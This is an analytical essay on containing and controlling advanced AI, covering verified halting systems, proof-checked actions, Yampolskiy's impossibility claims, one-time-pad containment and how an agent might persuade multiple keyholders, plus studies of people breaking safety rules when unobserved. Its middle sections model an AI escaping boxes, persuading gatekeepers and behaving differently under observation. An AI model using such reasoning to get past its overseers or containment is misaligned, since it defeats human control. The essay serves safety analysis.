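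Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but think it is a reason to build AI systems differently. Since nobody can check an arbitrary system, they propose that engineers start from parts with proven properties and join them only by operations that preserve those properties. A finite set of parts and operations would then yield infinitely many systems with the same guarantee.

Melo and colleagues' main example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always stops because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and submit each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. For an input of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly 10^30 checks, which would take a computer doing a billion a second about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest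 running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless dummy. The combined system can never release an output that the judge rejects, but it will release any harmful output that the judge accepts. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. This becomes harder as the capability gap widens, and experiments are needed to find out how well a weaker judge can do.

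The guarantee also weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent that acts, looks at the result and acts again. The agent might never stop, and a judge that approves each output separately does not assess the combined effect of thousands of them. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps in one of about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine one by one. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), but they acknowledge in the 2024 text that always stopping does not make a machine aligned and only makes its alignment possible to check in principle.

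### Actions that come with a proof

In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed a strict form of the checkpoint that errs on the side of caution. Under their scheme, a powerful AI system must supply a mathematical proof that an action meets a formal safety requirement. It may take the action only if a simple, trusted program checks each step and finds the proof valid.

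This scheme is attractive because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 works takes only a moment. The more capable system finds the proof, so the checker can be simple and the system doesn't have to be trusted. This is one of the few proposals in which a wide capability gap isn't an obstacle in itself, and a more capable system might be easier to use because it would find more proofs. The undecidability result doesn't block the scheme either, since it refuses harmless actions that nobody can prove harmless.

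The main objection is that a proof applies only to a description of the world, which may be inaccurate. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if its steel has the rated strength. If the steel is weaker, the bridge may collapse even though the proof contains no mistake. To prove that a new drug will harm nobody, a system would need a mathematical description of the human body that is accurate in every relevant respect, and nobody has one. Someone must also define "harm" formally, and an agent that searches for actions that satisfy the definition may find the nearest unblocked strategy, which is still harmful but has a valid proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification, the existing method for proving software correct, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, in uses such as train scheduling. They think those restrictions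 would rule out the work people most want from a superintelligence, on problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider considers an AI that acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and that tries to build a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, and Haider concludes that the AI cannot prove its successor reliable. This is an obstacle to approving in advance everything a successor may do, but a checker can still examine one proof about one action, which is all the scheme requires. The scheme therefore looks most promising in settings that people can describe completely, such as a computer's memory, where a rule might forbid a program from writing outside its own part, and least promising for actions whose effects depend on how people respond.

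### Yampolskiy's case that control is impossible

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes a much broader claim than the undecidability theorem. It takes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and tries to prove that humanity can't stay safely in control of it while benefiting from it. The paper quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people call something "impossible" either when a proof from stated axioms rules it out or when they can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he aims to show impossibility in the first sense, but only part of his argument does so.

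He distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger needs exercise.

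Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. If a machine is ordered to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This proves that no agent can carry out every order that could be put into words. But that is equally true of a soldier or a sheepdog, so it has nothing to do with intelligence. It also has little to do with safety, because a machine could report that the order makes no sense, and the order that matters most, "switch yourself off", contains no contradiction.

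Yampolskiy's case against delegated control rests on judgements about values. If the machine decides everything, people are by definition not in control. He says they would not be safe either, because an ideal adviser would have values different from ours, and one with the same values "would not be very useful". But a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, his recovery, and still be useful because she knows more medicine. Yampolskiy's worry that a superintelligence might reshape people to suit its own values is serious, but he hasn't proved that it would.

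Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the other two, each trading some safety for some control and guaranteeing neither. His graph shows control falling and autonomy rising as capability grows, but he gives no measurements or derivation for the curves. Even if both extremes fail, a point between them may be acceptable. He allows that a balanced system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk.

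He then adds impossibility results from other fields, and admits that he has to cherry-pick because he quotes them in extracts. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that does its job as well as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and many safeguards aim for much less, such as a prison wall, which holds people in without modelling their thoughts.

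Other impossibility arguments treat prediction as necessary for control. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour may still stay within known limits. If the surrounding software rejects illegal moves, a chess program that plays better than any human can only play legal ones, even though nobody can predict which. Haider still recommends managing risk through monitoring, partial verification and human oversight.

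That leaves only the result that no method can guarantee perfect control of every possible system for every order someone might give it. Yampolskiy's wider conclusion also depends on his all-or-nothing standard of safety. He is right that nobody has proved the opposite claim either. The optimists he quotes mostly offer opinions, such as one writer's estimate of about an 80% chance that researchers will align advanced AI with its operators' goals.

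### Limits that hold at any level of intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater dispute the assumption, common in discussions of superintelligence, that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from taking over. The online essay *option control* calls this assumption the "need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" hypothesis. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would base safeguards on limits from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of changing the physical world. They want designers to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any attacker. Engineers write down what the attacker can do, choose basic components that rest on mathematics or physics, combine these into procedures, and make the procedures practical enough for people to follow.

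In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's worked scenario, Alice sends a message to Bob, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add defences. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt codes designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally turn to the one-time pad.

Most codes in daily use depend on computational complexity. Breaking them by trying every key would take too long. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion each second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that the codes in common use have no shortcut. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that the theorems of complexity theory mostly concern methods that must work on every instance of a problem as the instances get larger. A particular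 instance may contain some regularity that makes it easy to solve. The limit on brute force is firm, but it doesn't show that a very capable agent would have to use brute force.

The one-time pad has no such gap. Suppose Alice wants to send the word STAY. She and Bob already share a key of four random numbers between 0 and 25, here 5, 11, 20 and 9. She moves each letter forward by the matching number, going back to A after Z, and gets XEUH. Bob moves the letters back and reads STAY. AIvan sees only XEUH. If he tries the key 5, 11, 20, 9, he gets STAY, but if he tries 18, 19, 16, 3, he gets FLEE. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible keys, and each turns XEUH into a different four-letter string. Since Alice chose the key at random, every key was equally likely.

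AIvan therefore learns nothing from XEUH about which word Alice sent. If he thought beforehand that STAY was twice as likely as FLEE, he should still think so afterwards. In symbols, P(M | C) = P(M), where M is the message and C is the coded text. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. More computing power or a cleverer method wouldn't help, because the coded text doesn't contain the information AIvan needs.

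The proof holds only if the key is truly random, as long as the message, known only to Alice and Bob, and never used twice. People have failed to meet these conditions. A contributor to *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, an online discussion, recalls that the one-time pad failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. In the best-known case, American codebreakers could read some Soviet messages because Soviet officials had issued duplicate key pages. The pad also protects only the content of a message in transit. It could stop an AI from reading a launch code it intercepts, but it can't restrain an AI that already has permission to do damage.

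### Experiments take time

The need to test ideas limits physical action. For example, greater intelligence doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to estimate how much intelligence could speed up discovery when every test takes a fixed time.

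In the model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 1%, an ordinary agent with β at 0.1 succeeds in 10.9% of tests and a superintelligent one with β at 0.9 succeeds in 90.1%, about 8.3 times as often. As good hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards an upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

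In Luuk's simulations, the superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each physical test took 100 units, but only 9.4 in a digital setting where each test took one unit. When some steps in the digital setting required approval, the superintelligent agent went from being 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one to 2.8 times as fast, because waiting adds time for both agents. For example, if one agent needs 90 hours and another needs 10, a 20-hour wait for each cuts the ratio from 9 to about 3.7.

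These figures depend heavily on Luuk's assumptions. Since β can't exceed 1, an agent that starts at 0.1 can never face one more than 10 times as fast. If people belong at 0.001 on the same scale, the limit is 1,000 times, and the model includes no way to measure where they belong. Luuk also assumes that each test takes a fixed time, but a better experimenter might learn more from each test, run many at once, or find the answer in old data. The argument is stronger without the numbers. Some tests can't be hurried, so an agent that needs new physical technology will probably need time to develop it, and people may notice. Luuk accepts that the protection is weak in purely digital work, where tests are fast, and that an agent with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure without discovering anything new.

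### People as the weak point

Even if a code is unbreakable, someone has the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a side channel, a way to get around the protected part of a system without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is uncertain and exposes the attacker to detection, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action or by splitting a secret among them.

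Requiring several keyholders to agree makes any one attempt much less likely to succeed, but an agent that can keep trying may still get through. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 30% chance of persuading any one keyholder. If five must all agree and each decides independently, its chance of success is 0.3^5 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%. But if the agent can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)^1000, or about 91%.

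| Keyholders | Chance of persuading each | Chance that all agree in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.24% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Ten keyholders would make the defence strong again, until the agent became twice as persuasive. Adding people therefore works best if the agent remains about as persuasive as the designers expected, which is hard to guarantee for an agent more capable than any they have tested.

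The keyholders' independence is also doubtful, because they may share an employer, a training course and a set of beliefs. Suppose one attempt in ten uses an argument that persuades all five, while each person's overall chance of agreeing remains 0.3. All five then agree in about 10% of attempts, about forty times as often as if they decided independently. Choosing keyholders from different organisations may reduce the risk more than adding another colleague from the same office.

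Detection greatly helps the defenders. If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance that someone reports it, and a report ends the attempts, the agent's chance of ever persuading all five independent keyholders falls from 91% to under 5%. The argument that persuasion is risky for the attacker is therefore strong, provided that people recognise attempts and somebody acts on the report.

The best-known evidence that a single gatekeeper may not be enough comes from role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a box and tried, by text, to persuade another person playing its gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded with some gatekeepers and failed with others. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the exercise in support of Bostrom's worry that a boxed AI may manipulate the person reading its output. The exercise shows little more than that such manipulation is possible. There were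 only a handful of games, the players were volunteers with little at stake, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. His successes suggest that a more persuasive machine could succeed too, but we can't infer from them how often it would, or whether it could persuade five gatekeepers who all had to agree. His failures aren't evidence of safety either, since a superintelligence might be more persuasive than he was.

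### Objections to the RAND proposal

Critics of the RAND report think its strongest part is the treatment of persuasion, though they are not sure that defenders could reliably make an AI's chance of success tiny. They are much less impressed by the technical safeguards, because air gaps, which separate a computer from all networks, did not stop the Stuxnet worm, and people with keys or passwords can defeat shielding and cryptography. They object especially to the report's suggestion that many existing safeguards might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent agent, because ordinary human attackers have already got past them.

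Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect defenders to use several layers and don't promise a perfect barrier, so one breached air gap doesn't refute their proposal. The objection does apply, however, to the stronger suggestion about existing safeguards. A barrier that people have crossed may still delay a superintelligence, but its record gives no reason to expect that it will keep one out.

Speed is a harder problem for the proposal. The report calls for repeated, thorough reassessment of security, which the critics say could take years. If AI capabilities rise faster than that, defenders will be working from an outdated account of what the attacker can do. Delaying the attacker helps only if defenders can use the time to act before the next layer fails.

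Safeguards would also have to protect far more than one message between Alice and Bob. The critics list nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars, and doubt that anyone could surround all of these with careful keyholders. An agent that developed new weapons from new science might not need access to any of them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call the idea a hypothesis, but that leaves open how defenders would cover so many targets. The critics do see one large advantage in safeguards around the targets, which is that they would work against any AI, including one that a careless developer or a hostile state had released, whereas a box protects people only from the system inside it.

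Much therefore depends on setting limits before an agent escapes. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has already spread across the world's computers. Some of the drastic measures he examines would severely disrupt essential services and still probably fail, because the internet has so many alternative routes.

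## Studies of people who break safety rules they know

Any safeguard that needs a keyholder, an inspector or an overseer depends on people following procedures. Studies of how often people comply test the claim that people who know a rule may still break it. They also give developers some idea of how much they can rely on the people who operate their safeguards.

### Four kinds of violation

The psychologist James Reason became interested in violations after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. The operators had made mistakes, but just before the explosion they had also deliberately departed from safe procedures so that engineers could repeat a test of an electrical device. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, describes most violations as non-malevolent, because the person does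 not intend the harm that sometimes follows. Reason calls the main kinds routine, optimising, situational and exceptional.

Routine violations are habitual short cuts. People crossing a city park between a bus stop and an underground station, for example, wear muddy tracks through the grass because the planned paths take longer. According to Reason, these habits are common where nobody punishes the short cut or rewards compliance.

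Optimising violations serve a personal goal unrelated to the job, such as excitement. A ship's officer bored on a long voyage may sail closer to an approaching vessel than the procedures allow, to show how well he handles his ship. James Reason says this contributed to several collisions.

Situational violations occur when people can't both do the job and keep the rule. British Rail forbade its shunters, who coupled wagons together, to stand between the wagons while an engine was pushing them. But the shackle was sometimes too short to reach until the wagons met and briefly squeezed the buffers together, so a shunter could couple the wagons only by standing between them as they met. Some shunters died every year when the buffers trapped them.

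Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar circumstances. In one of Reason's examples, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. His colleague has learned to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in to help and collapses too. This has happened several times, with fatal results. Other exceptional violations save lives. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of the captain who landed an airliner in the Hudson River.

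The argument about AI depends on cases in which the person could have complied. The park users and the bored officer are therefore better evidence than the shunter, who could not couple the wagons without breaking the rule, or the man at the edge of the pit, who had almost no time to think. One kind of violation can also turn into another. Reason observes that workers who have to break a rule often find the work easier that way and keep breaking it out of habit.

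### Hand hygiene in hospitals

Hand hygiene is an unusually well-measured case. Hospital staff know the rule, following it takes little effort, and observers can count how often they do. The World Health Organization asks staff to clean their hands before touching a patient or starting a clean or sterile procedure, and after touching a patient, touching the patient's surroundings, or risking exposure to body fluids. Compliance is the share of these occasions on which they do.

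Staff typically clean their hands on about half of the required occasions or fewer. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* (Livorsi, Goedken and colleagues, 2018) gives a range of 34% to 57%. *Smart Hand Sanitisers in the Workplace* (Madden, Rutter and colleagues, 2022) cites a systematic review by Erasmus and colleagues, who found that most reported rates were below 50%. Madden and colleagues divide the reasons for missed occasions into ignorance, forgetting and choice, and only those missed by choice are violations. Staff may choose not to clean their hands because the product irritates their skin, they think cleaning is unnecessary, or they are short of time.

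One way to separate ignorance from the other reasons is to compare what the same kind of staff do when they know they are being watched and when they don't. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports such a comparison at a teaching hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The Hawthorne effect is the change in people's behaviour when they know they are being observed. Over 15 months, 38 open observers, mostly nurses, and 93 hidden observers, mostly medical students, recorded 31,522 occasions that called for clean hands. The students watched during their ward rounds and memorised what they saw in a short code.

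The open observers might have happened to visit better wards or quieter shifts. Wu and colleagues therefore matched each openly observed occasion, where possible, with a secretly observed one from the same department, occupation, type of location and time of day. Across the 3,047 matched pairs, compliance was 78% with an open observer and 55% with a hidden one.

| Group or place | Matched pairs | Compliance with an open observer | Compliance with a hidden observer | Gap in percentage points |
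|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,047 | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |
| Nurses | 2,105 | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 619 | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care units | 880 | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Outpatient clinics | 133 | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |

Hand hygiene compliance was about 30 points higher under open observation than under hidden observation for nurses, and 11 points higher for physicians. Nurses looked 16 points better than physicians under open observation but were 3 points worse under hidden observation. The hospital had started training medical students in hand hygiene because it believed that doctors had the lowest compliance of any staff. An overseer who relies on open inspection may therefore misjudge both how often people break the rule and which group needs attention.

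Staff missed about 45 of every 100 occasions when the observer was hidden, and about 22 when the observer was open. Ignorance of the rule or a lack of soap can't explain the difference, because being watched doesn't teach staff the rule or provide soap. But an observer may remind people of a rule they would otherwise forget, so the comparison can't show how many of the misses were deliberate.

Interviews fill part of this gap. Livorsi and colleagues spoke to 108 staff at ten hospitals for US veterans, where auditors tried to keep their role secret. One infection-control specialist described a nurse who saw the auditors arrive and left the nurses' station to tell colleagues in an intensive care room to wash their hands. At another hospital, students acted as hidden observers, but staff worked out who they were within about a month. These accounts show that people do knowingly adjust to audits,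 though interviews can't establish how often. Developers face a similar problem if an AI model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The matched design has weaknesses too, because the two occasions in a pair usually involved different people, and a student on a ward round may see a different part of the day's work from a nurse with a clipboard. Wu and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by giving both groups of observers nearly identical training and the same test. Other researchers found gaps in the same direction, from 7 to 34 points when they compared open with hidden observers and from 55 to 64 points when they compared observers with an electronic system. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size varies widely from place to place.

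*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* (Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues, 2022) studied an intensive care unit in Beer Sheva, Israel. Hand hygiene compliance measured through closed-circuit cameras was 41.5% in 2017, but it was about 64% when infection-control staff later stood in the unit and watched. The unit's staff knew that someone might be observing them through the cameras, so the difference suggests that a general awareness of monitoring is a weak substitute for a visible overseer.

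### Attempts to raise compliance

The nurses in Beer Sheva also tried personal feedback. After each session they told workers about their mistakes, with special emphasis on sterile technique. When Livshiz-Riven and colleagues used the cameras again in 2019 and 2020, overall compliance was 42%, almost exactly the same as before. But compliance had changed a lot in particular situations. It rose from 13% to 52% before sterile procedures and from 25% to 48% after exposure to body fluids, while it fell from 55% to 33% before contact with a patient and from 58% to 30% after contact with the patient's surroundings.

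One explanation is that the workers gave more attention to what the nurses had stressed and less to everything else. If so, the feedback changed which rules people kept but not how often they kept them. But the evidence for this is thin, because the unit had no comparison group, its staff changed during the study, the last period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of the percentages are based on a few dozen occasions.

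*Hand hygiene improvement of individual healthcare workers* describes a broader campaign that did better. Average compliance among 280 intensive-care workers in seven hospitals rose from 43.1% to 58.7%. About 62% of the workers improved, 28% did not change, and nearly 10% got worse. Compliance in this last group fell from 50% to 41%. One hospital improved from 47% to 79%, and another from 44% to 49%. Chance explains some of the individual changes, since workers who happened to do well in the first round would tend to do less well in the second. The workers who got worse had indeed started from a higher rate than those who improved.

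*The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) used data from electronic badges on 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, covering 13.7 million occasions for hand cleaning. It estimated that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points on average between the start and end of a 12-hour shift. The fall was steeper when the work was more intense, and compliance recovered after longer breaks between shifts. Caregivers don't forget the purpose of hand washing during a shift, so this result is good evidence that compliance depends on more than knowledge. Dai and colleagues attribute the fall to fatigue, which the badges could not measure directly. The people who oversee AI models will also tire over a shift, even though the models don't tire as nurses do.

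*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), a later study by Staats, Dai and colleagues, followed 71 hospital units that began to track whether individuals cleaned their hands. Compliance rose substantially, but the gain gradually faded over three and a half years. In units that stopped tracking individuals, compliance fell below its level before the monitoring began. Perhaps staff had come to clean their hands because someone was checking, and had lost some of their own motivation to do it. The badge data can't confirm this, because they record actions and not motives. Some units may also have dropped the system for reasons connected with their compliance, which could account for part of the fall. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will keep complying after close supervision ends.

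People may also comply more readily when a rule protects them. At nine of the veterans' hospitals, Livorsi and colleagues' own auditors found that staff cleaned their hands on 49.8% of entries to a patient's room and 63.9% of exits. In Kaohsiung, the hidden observers recorded 47% compliance before staff touched a patient and 60% afterwards. Cleaning hands beforehand mainly protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards also protects the worker. But the cameras in Beer Sheva at first showed only 25% compliance after exposure to body fluids, when the worker's own risk is most obvious, so self-protection can't be the whole explanation.

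### Drivers, pilots and what they report

Surveys, like the AAA Foundation's survey of drivers who text, depend on what people admit, so they probably understate how often people break rules. Madden and colleagues note that people who report on their own hand cleaning may describe what they intend to do instead of what they do. Even so, in a survey during the COVID-19 outbreak, almost 35% of men and 23% of women admitted not washing their hands after coughing, sneezing or blowing their nose.

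Flight recorders avoid this problem. Airlines generally require pilots to break off a landing and go round again if the approach is unstable at a set height, meaning that the aircraft's speed, path or rate of descent is outside the limits. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that pilots do this on only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots are highly trained, and their own lives are at stake. Some of the remaining 97% were errors rather than violations, but the recordings can't distinguish the two because they don't show whether the pilot knew the approach was unstable. Some pilots may also have judged that going round again would be riskier than landing.

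*When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* (Francescutti, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) reports that cockpit observers have watched crews on nearly 20,000 ordinary flights at more than 70 airlines since 1996, and have found at least one deliberate departure from procedure on nearly half of the flights. A departure may be trivial, so this doesn't mean that half of all flights were dangerous. Crews who deliberately broke a rule were also two to three times as likely to make unintended errors. The violations may have caused the errors by taking crews into situations that their procedures did not cover, or difficult flights may produce more of both.

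### Why people break rules they accept

The simplest explanation is that breaking a rule usually brings an immediate benefit, while any harm is distant and unlikely. James Reason weighs saved time, easier work and met deadlines against accidents, injury and punishment. Suppose a worker skips a two-minute precaution that prevents an accident once in 100,000 jobs. After 1,000 jobs he has saved more than 33 hours and has a 99% chance of having had no accident. If 10,000 workers do the same, they can expect about 100 accidents. Almost every worker could conclude from his own experience that the precaution is a waste of time, even though the group would be much safer with it.

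*The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) describes a case Mascini heard about at a Dutch factory that made coke, a fuel for steelmaking. A mechanic had moved his fire extinguishers and hoses to another oven when he remembered two bolts that still needed grinding. Like the texting driver, he could have followed the rule, but fetching the equipment back would have taken half an hour. He ground the bolts quickly while a colleague kept watch, although he knew that the rule was there because of the danger of fire and gas.

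Reason would rather make compliance more attractive than increase the penalties for violations, for instance by writing procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the job. Deterrence theory addresses whether stiffer penalties work, but in the case of the two bolts they would not have deterred the mechanic unless someone was likely to catch him or her.

#### Past violations without harm

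When nothing goes wrong, people also learn that they can break the rule safely. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized when water entered the car deck. Reason thinks the crew and the Chernobyl operators had probably committed similar violations before without suffering for it. The violation became fatal only in combination with other conditions. On the ferry, two officers had to supervise three separate operations, the captain assumed the doors were shut unless he was told otherwise, and management had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. Nobody aboard was in a position to foresee the combination.

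It is rational to learn from safe repetitions, but they provide less information than people tend to think. After 1,000 repetitions without an accident, the risk per repetition is unlikely to be more than about 3 in 1,000. But the same record would be unsurprising whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and that difference matters greatly if the accident would sink a ship.

Reason's research on drivers found that habitual violators overestimate their control over risky situations, underestimate the chance of a bad outcome, and rate themselves as more skilful than others. The people most likely to break rules are young men with a high opinion of their skills. They may be experienced and are not especially prone to error. Overconfidence may explain their rule-breaking better than ability does, as in the AAA Foundation's survey.

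#### Imitation and pressure to finish

Colleagues' behaviour is another influence. In *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 345 construction workers in China. Workers who reported more violations by their colleagues also tended to report more of their own, and the link was stronger for routine violations than for situational ones. The analysis suggests that routine violations spread because workers whose colleagues cut corners feel more pressure to produce, become more ambivalent about following the rules, and then cut corners too.

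A questionnaire given only once can't establish this order of events. Crew members share a supervisor, equipment and deadlines, which could lead them all to break rules without imitating each other. Someone who breaks a rule may also be quicker to believe that everyone else does. An experiment that randomly assigned workers to careful and careless crews would settle the question, but would be hard to justify ethically.

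Pressure to finish the job often comes from superiors. At the coke factory, a mechanical inspector told Mascini that welding near the gas-cleaning plant normally required a permit, fire extinguishers and a test for carbon monoxide. Once, when production was in trouble, the workers did only the gas test and started within ten minutes. When he raised this with his supervisors, they made a joke of it.

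Another worker refused to be lowered into a large tank in a container meant for scaffolding poles, so his shift supervisor went down in it himself. Afterwards the supervisor kept reminding him that the job had turned out all right. The supervisor was treating one safe outcome as proof that the risk had been acceptable, and discouraging further refusals. AI developers with a release date may put similar pressure on their safety staff.

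Urgency seems to have the same effect in hospitals. Francescutti and colleagues cite a study in which nurses broke the protocols for giving medicines up to 30% of the time in routine work and up to 53% in emergencies. Some of the emergency violations were probably justified, because a delay may harm a patient more than a missed check.

#### Good intentions that people do not carry out

Many people who break a rule had meant to keep it. Webb and Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened one group's intentions and then compared its behaviour with another group's. The groups' intentions differed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but their behaviour differed by only 0.36. The typical person in the first group therefore had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but behaved better than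 only about 64%.

These were experiments, so they show that changing people's intentions changes their behaviour, though by much less than one might hope. The effect was smaller when people had little control over the behaviour or when the circumstances encouraged habits. The average covers many kinds of behaviour, so it isn't an estimate for safety rules. But hand washing is more habitual than most behaviour, and a nurse can easily intend to do it every time and still fail.

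Construction workers in Hong Kong also seem to need enough control over their situation to follow safety rules. Tsang, Memon and Rowlinson (2025), in *A mixed-methods strategy to analyse the dynamics of safety violations*, surveyed 365 workers and then held 37 interviews. Workers who intended more strongly to take short cuts reported more violations, and that intention depended most on how far they felt able to follow the rules. The researchers asked workers, for example, whether working conditions or a lack of resources prevented them from complying. Because the workers reported their intentions and their violations in the same questionnaire, the link between the two may look stronger than it is.

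Reason describes a similar study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in violations: the operators' own expectation of breaking rules, the opportunity to work in another way, their sense of their own skill, and the quality of the planning. That share is unusually high for a study of behaviour, but the first factor may explain part of it, because people who expect to break a rule are often already breaking it.

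### Rules that people cannot follow as written

The main objection to treating human violations as failures of will is that some rules don't fit the work. The answers from Hong Kong point to this objection, and Mascini developed it at the coke factory. He accompanied the shifts for a month in 1995, and in 1998 he collected 104 questionnaires and interviewed 69 people. The employees rated the importance of healthy and safe production at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for good relations with colleagues and 2.3 for maximum profits. They followed most rules without hesitation but regularly broke some, most often because they considered a rule "impossible", meaning too general, far-fetched or even harmful in the circumstances.

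One repairman said it took him half an hour to collect the form, extinguishers and other gear required for a welding job of two or three minutes. He instead used a fire hose that was already there, which he thought was just as safe. He may have been wrong, since people who face a danger every day can stop noticing it. Mascini therefore asked what the managers thought. They usually insisted on the rules, but some broke the same rules when they did the work themselves. A shipping supervisor always told his staff to turn off a gas tap before a certain task, but sometimes left it on when he did the task himself because he knew he had twenty minutes before the gas returned.

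This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rules were bad. As Mascini acknowledges, the supervisor and his staff could all have had a false sense of security once they were doing the job themselves. The factory was also not typical. Its managers volunteered for the study because its accident rate had stayed above average despite heavy spending on safety.

Mascini cites better evidence from a study of electricians who worked on high-voltage power lines. Their managers called them foolhardy for leaving off some of their protective equipment. The electricians replied that wearing all of it made it harder to see their surroundings and to step in quickly if something went wrong. In other cases two rules conflict, so a person has to break one of them. A Dutch bar owner complained that the fire brigade told him to put his rubbish outside because it was a fire risk indoors, while the refuse service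 told him to keep it inside because it would dirty the street.

Reason explains that such problems build up because, after each accident, an organisation tends to ban the action that contributed to it. The list of permitted actions shrinks, but the work still requires the same actions, so eventually people can't do their jobs without breaking a rule. In the nuclear industry, he says, nearly 70% of problems with human performance came from bad procedures, including ones that were out of date, unworkable or missing. In a survey of 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in England, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used unofficial notes on how to do their jobs. Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy leaves out the risk that patching a list of rules after every accident will forbid something the work requires.

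Experts often decide for themselves which rules to follow. *To improve compliance with regulations, tap employee engagement* (Somers) describes a 17-month study by Joelle Evans and Susan Silbey, who shadowed and interviewed 30 scientists at a medical school laboratory. The scientists followed a regulation in full when they saw a danger to their bodies, the environment, their work and their relations with colleagues. If they saw only some of these dangers, they judged the rule case by case. Where no regulation covered a hazard, they made their own rules and expected everyone to follow them.

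Mascini concludes that only people who deliberately take a risk when they could have complied are clearly to blame. On this view, harsher enforcement is appropriate for the mechanic with the two bolts. It does little when superiors order workers to break a rule, and it may cause accidents when the rule itself is harmful. The overall rate of human violations is therefore a weaker measure of disobedience, since an unknown share of them were sensible. The mechanic's case still supports the more modest claim that knowing a rule is not enough to make people follow it.

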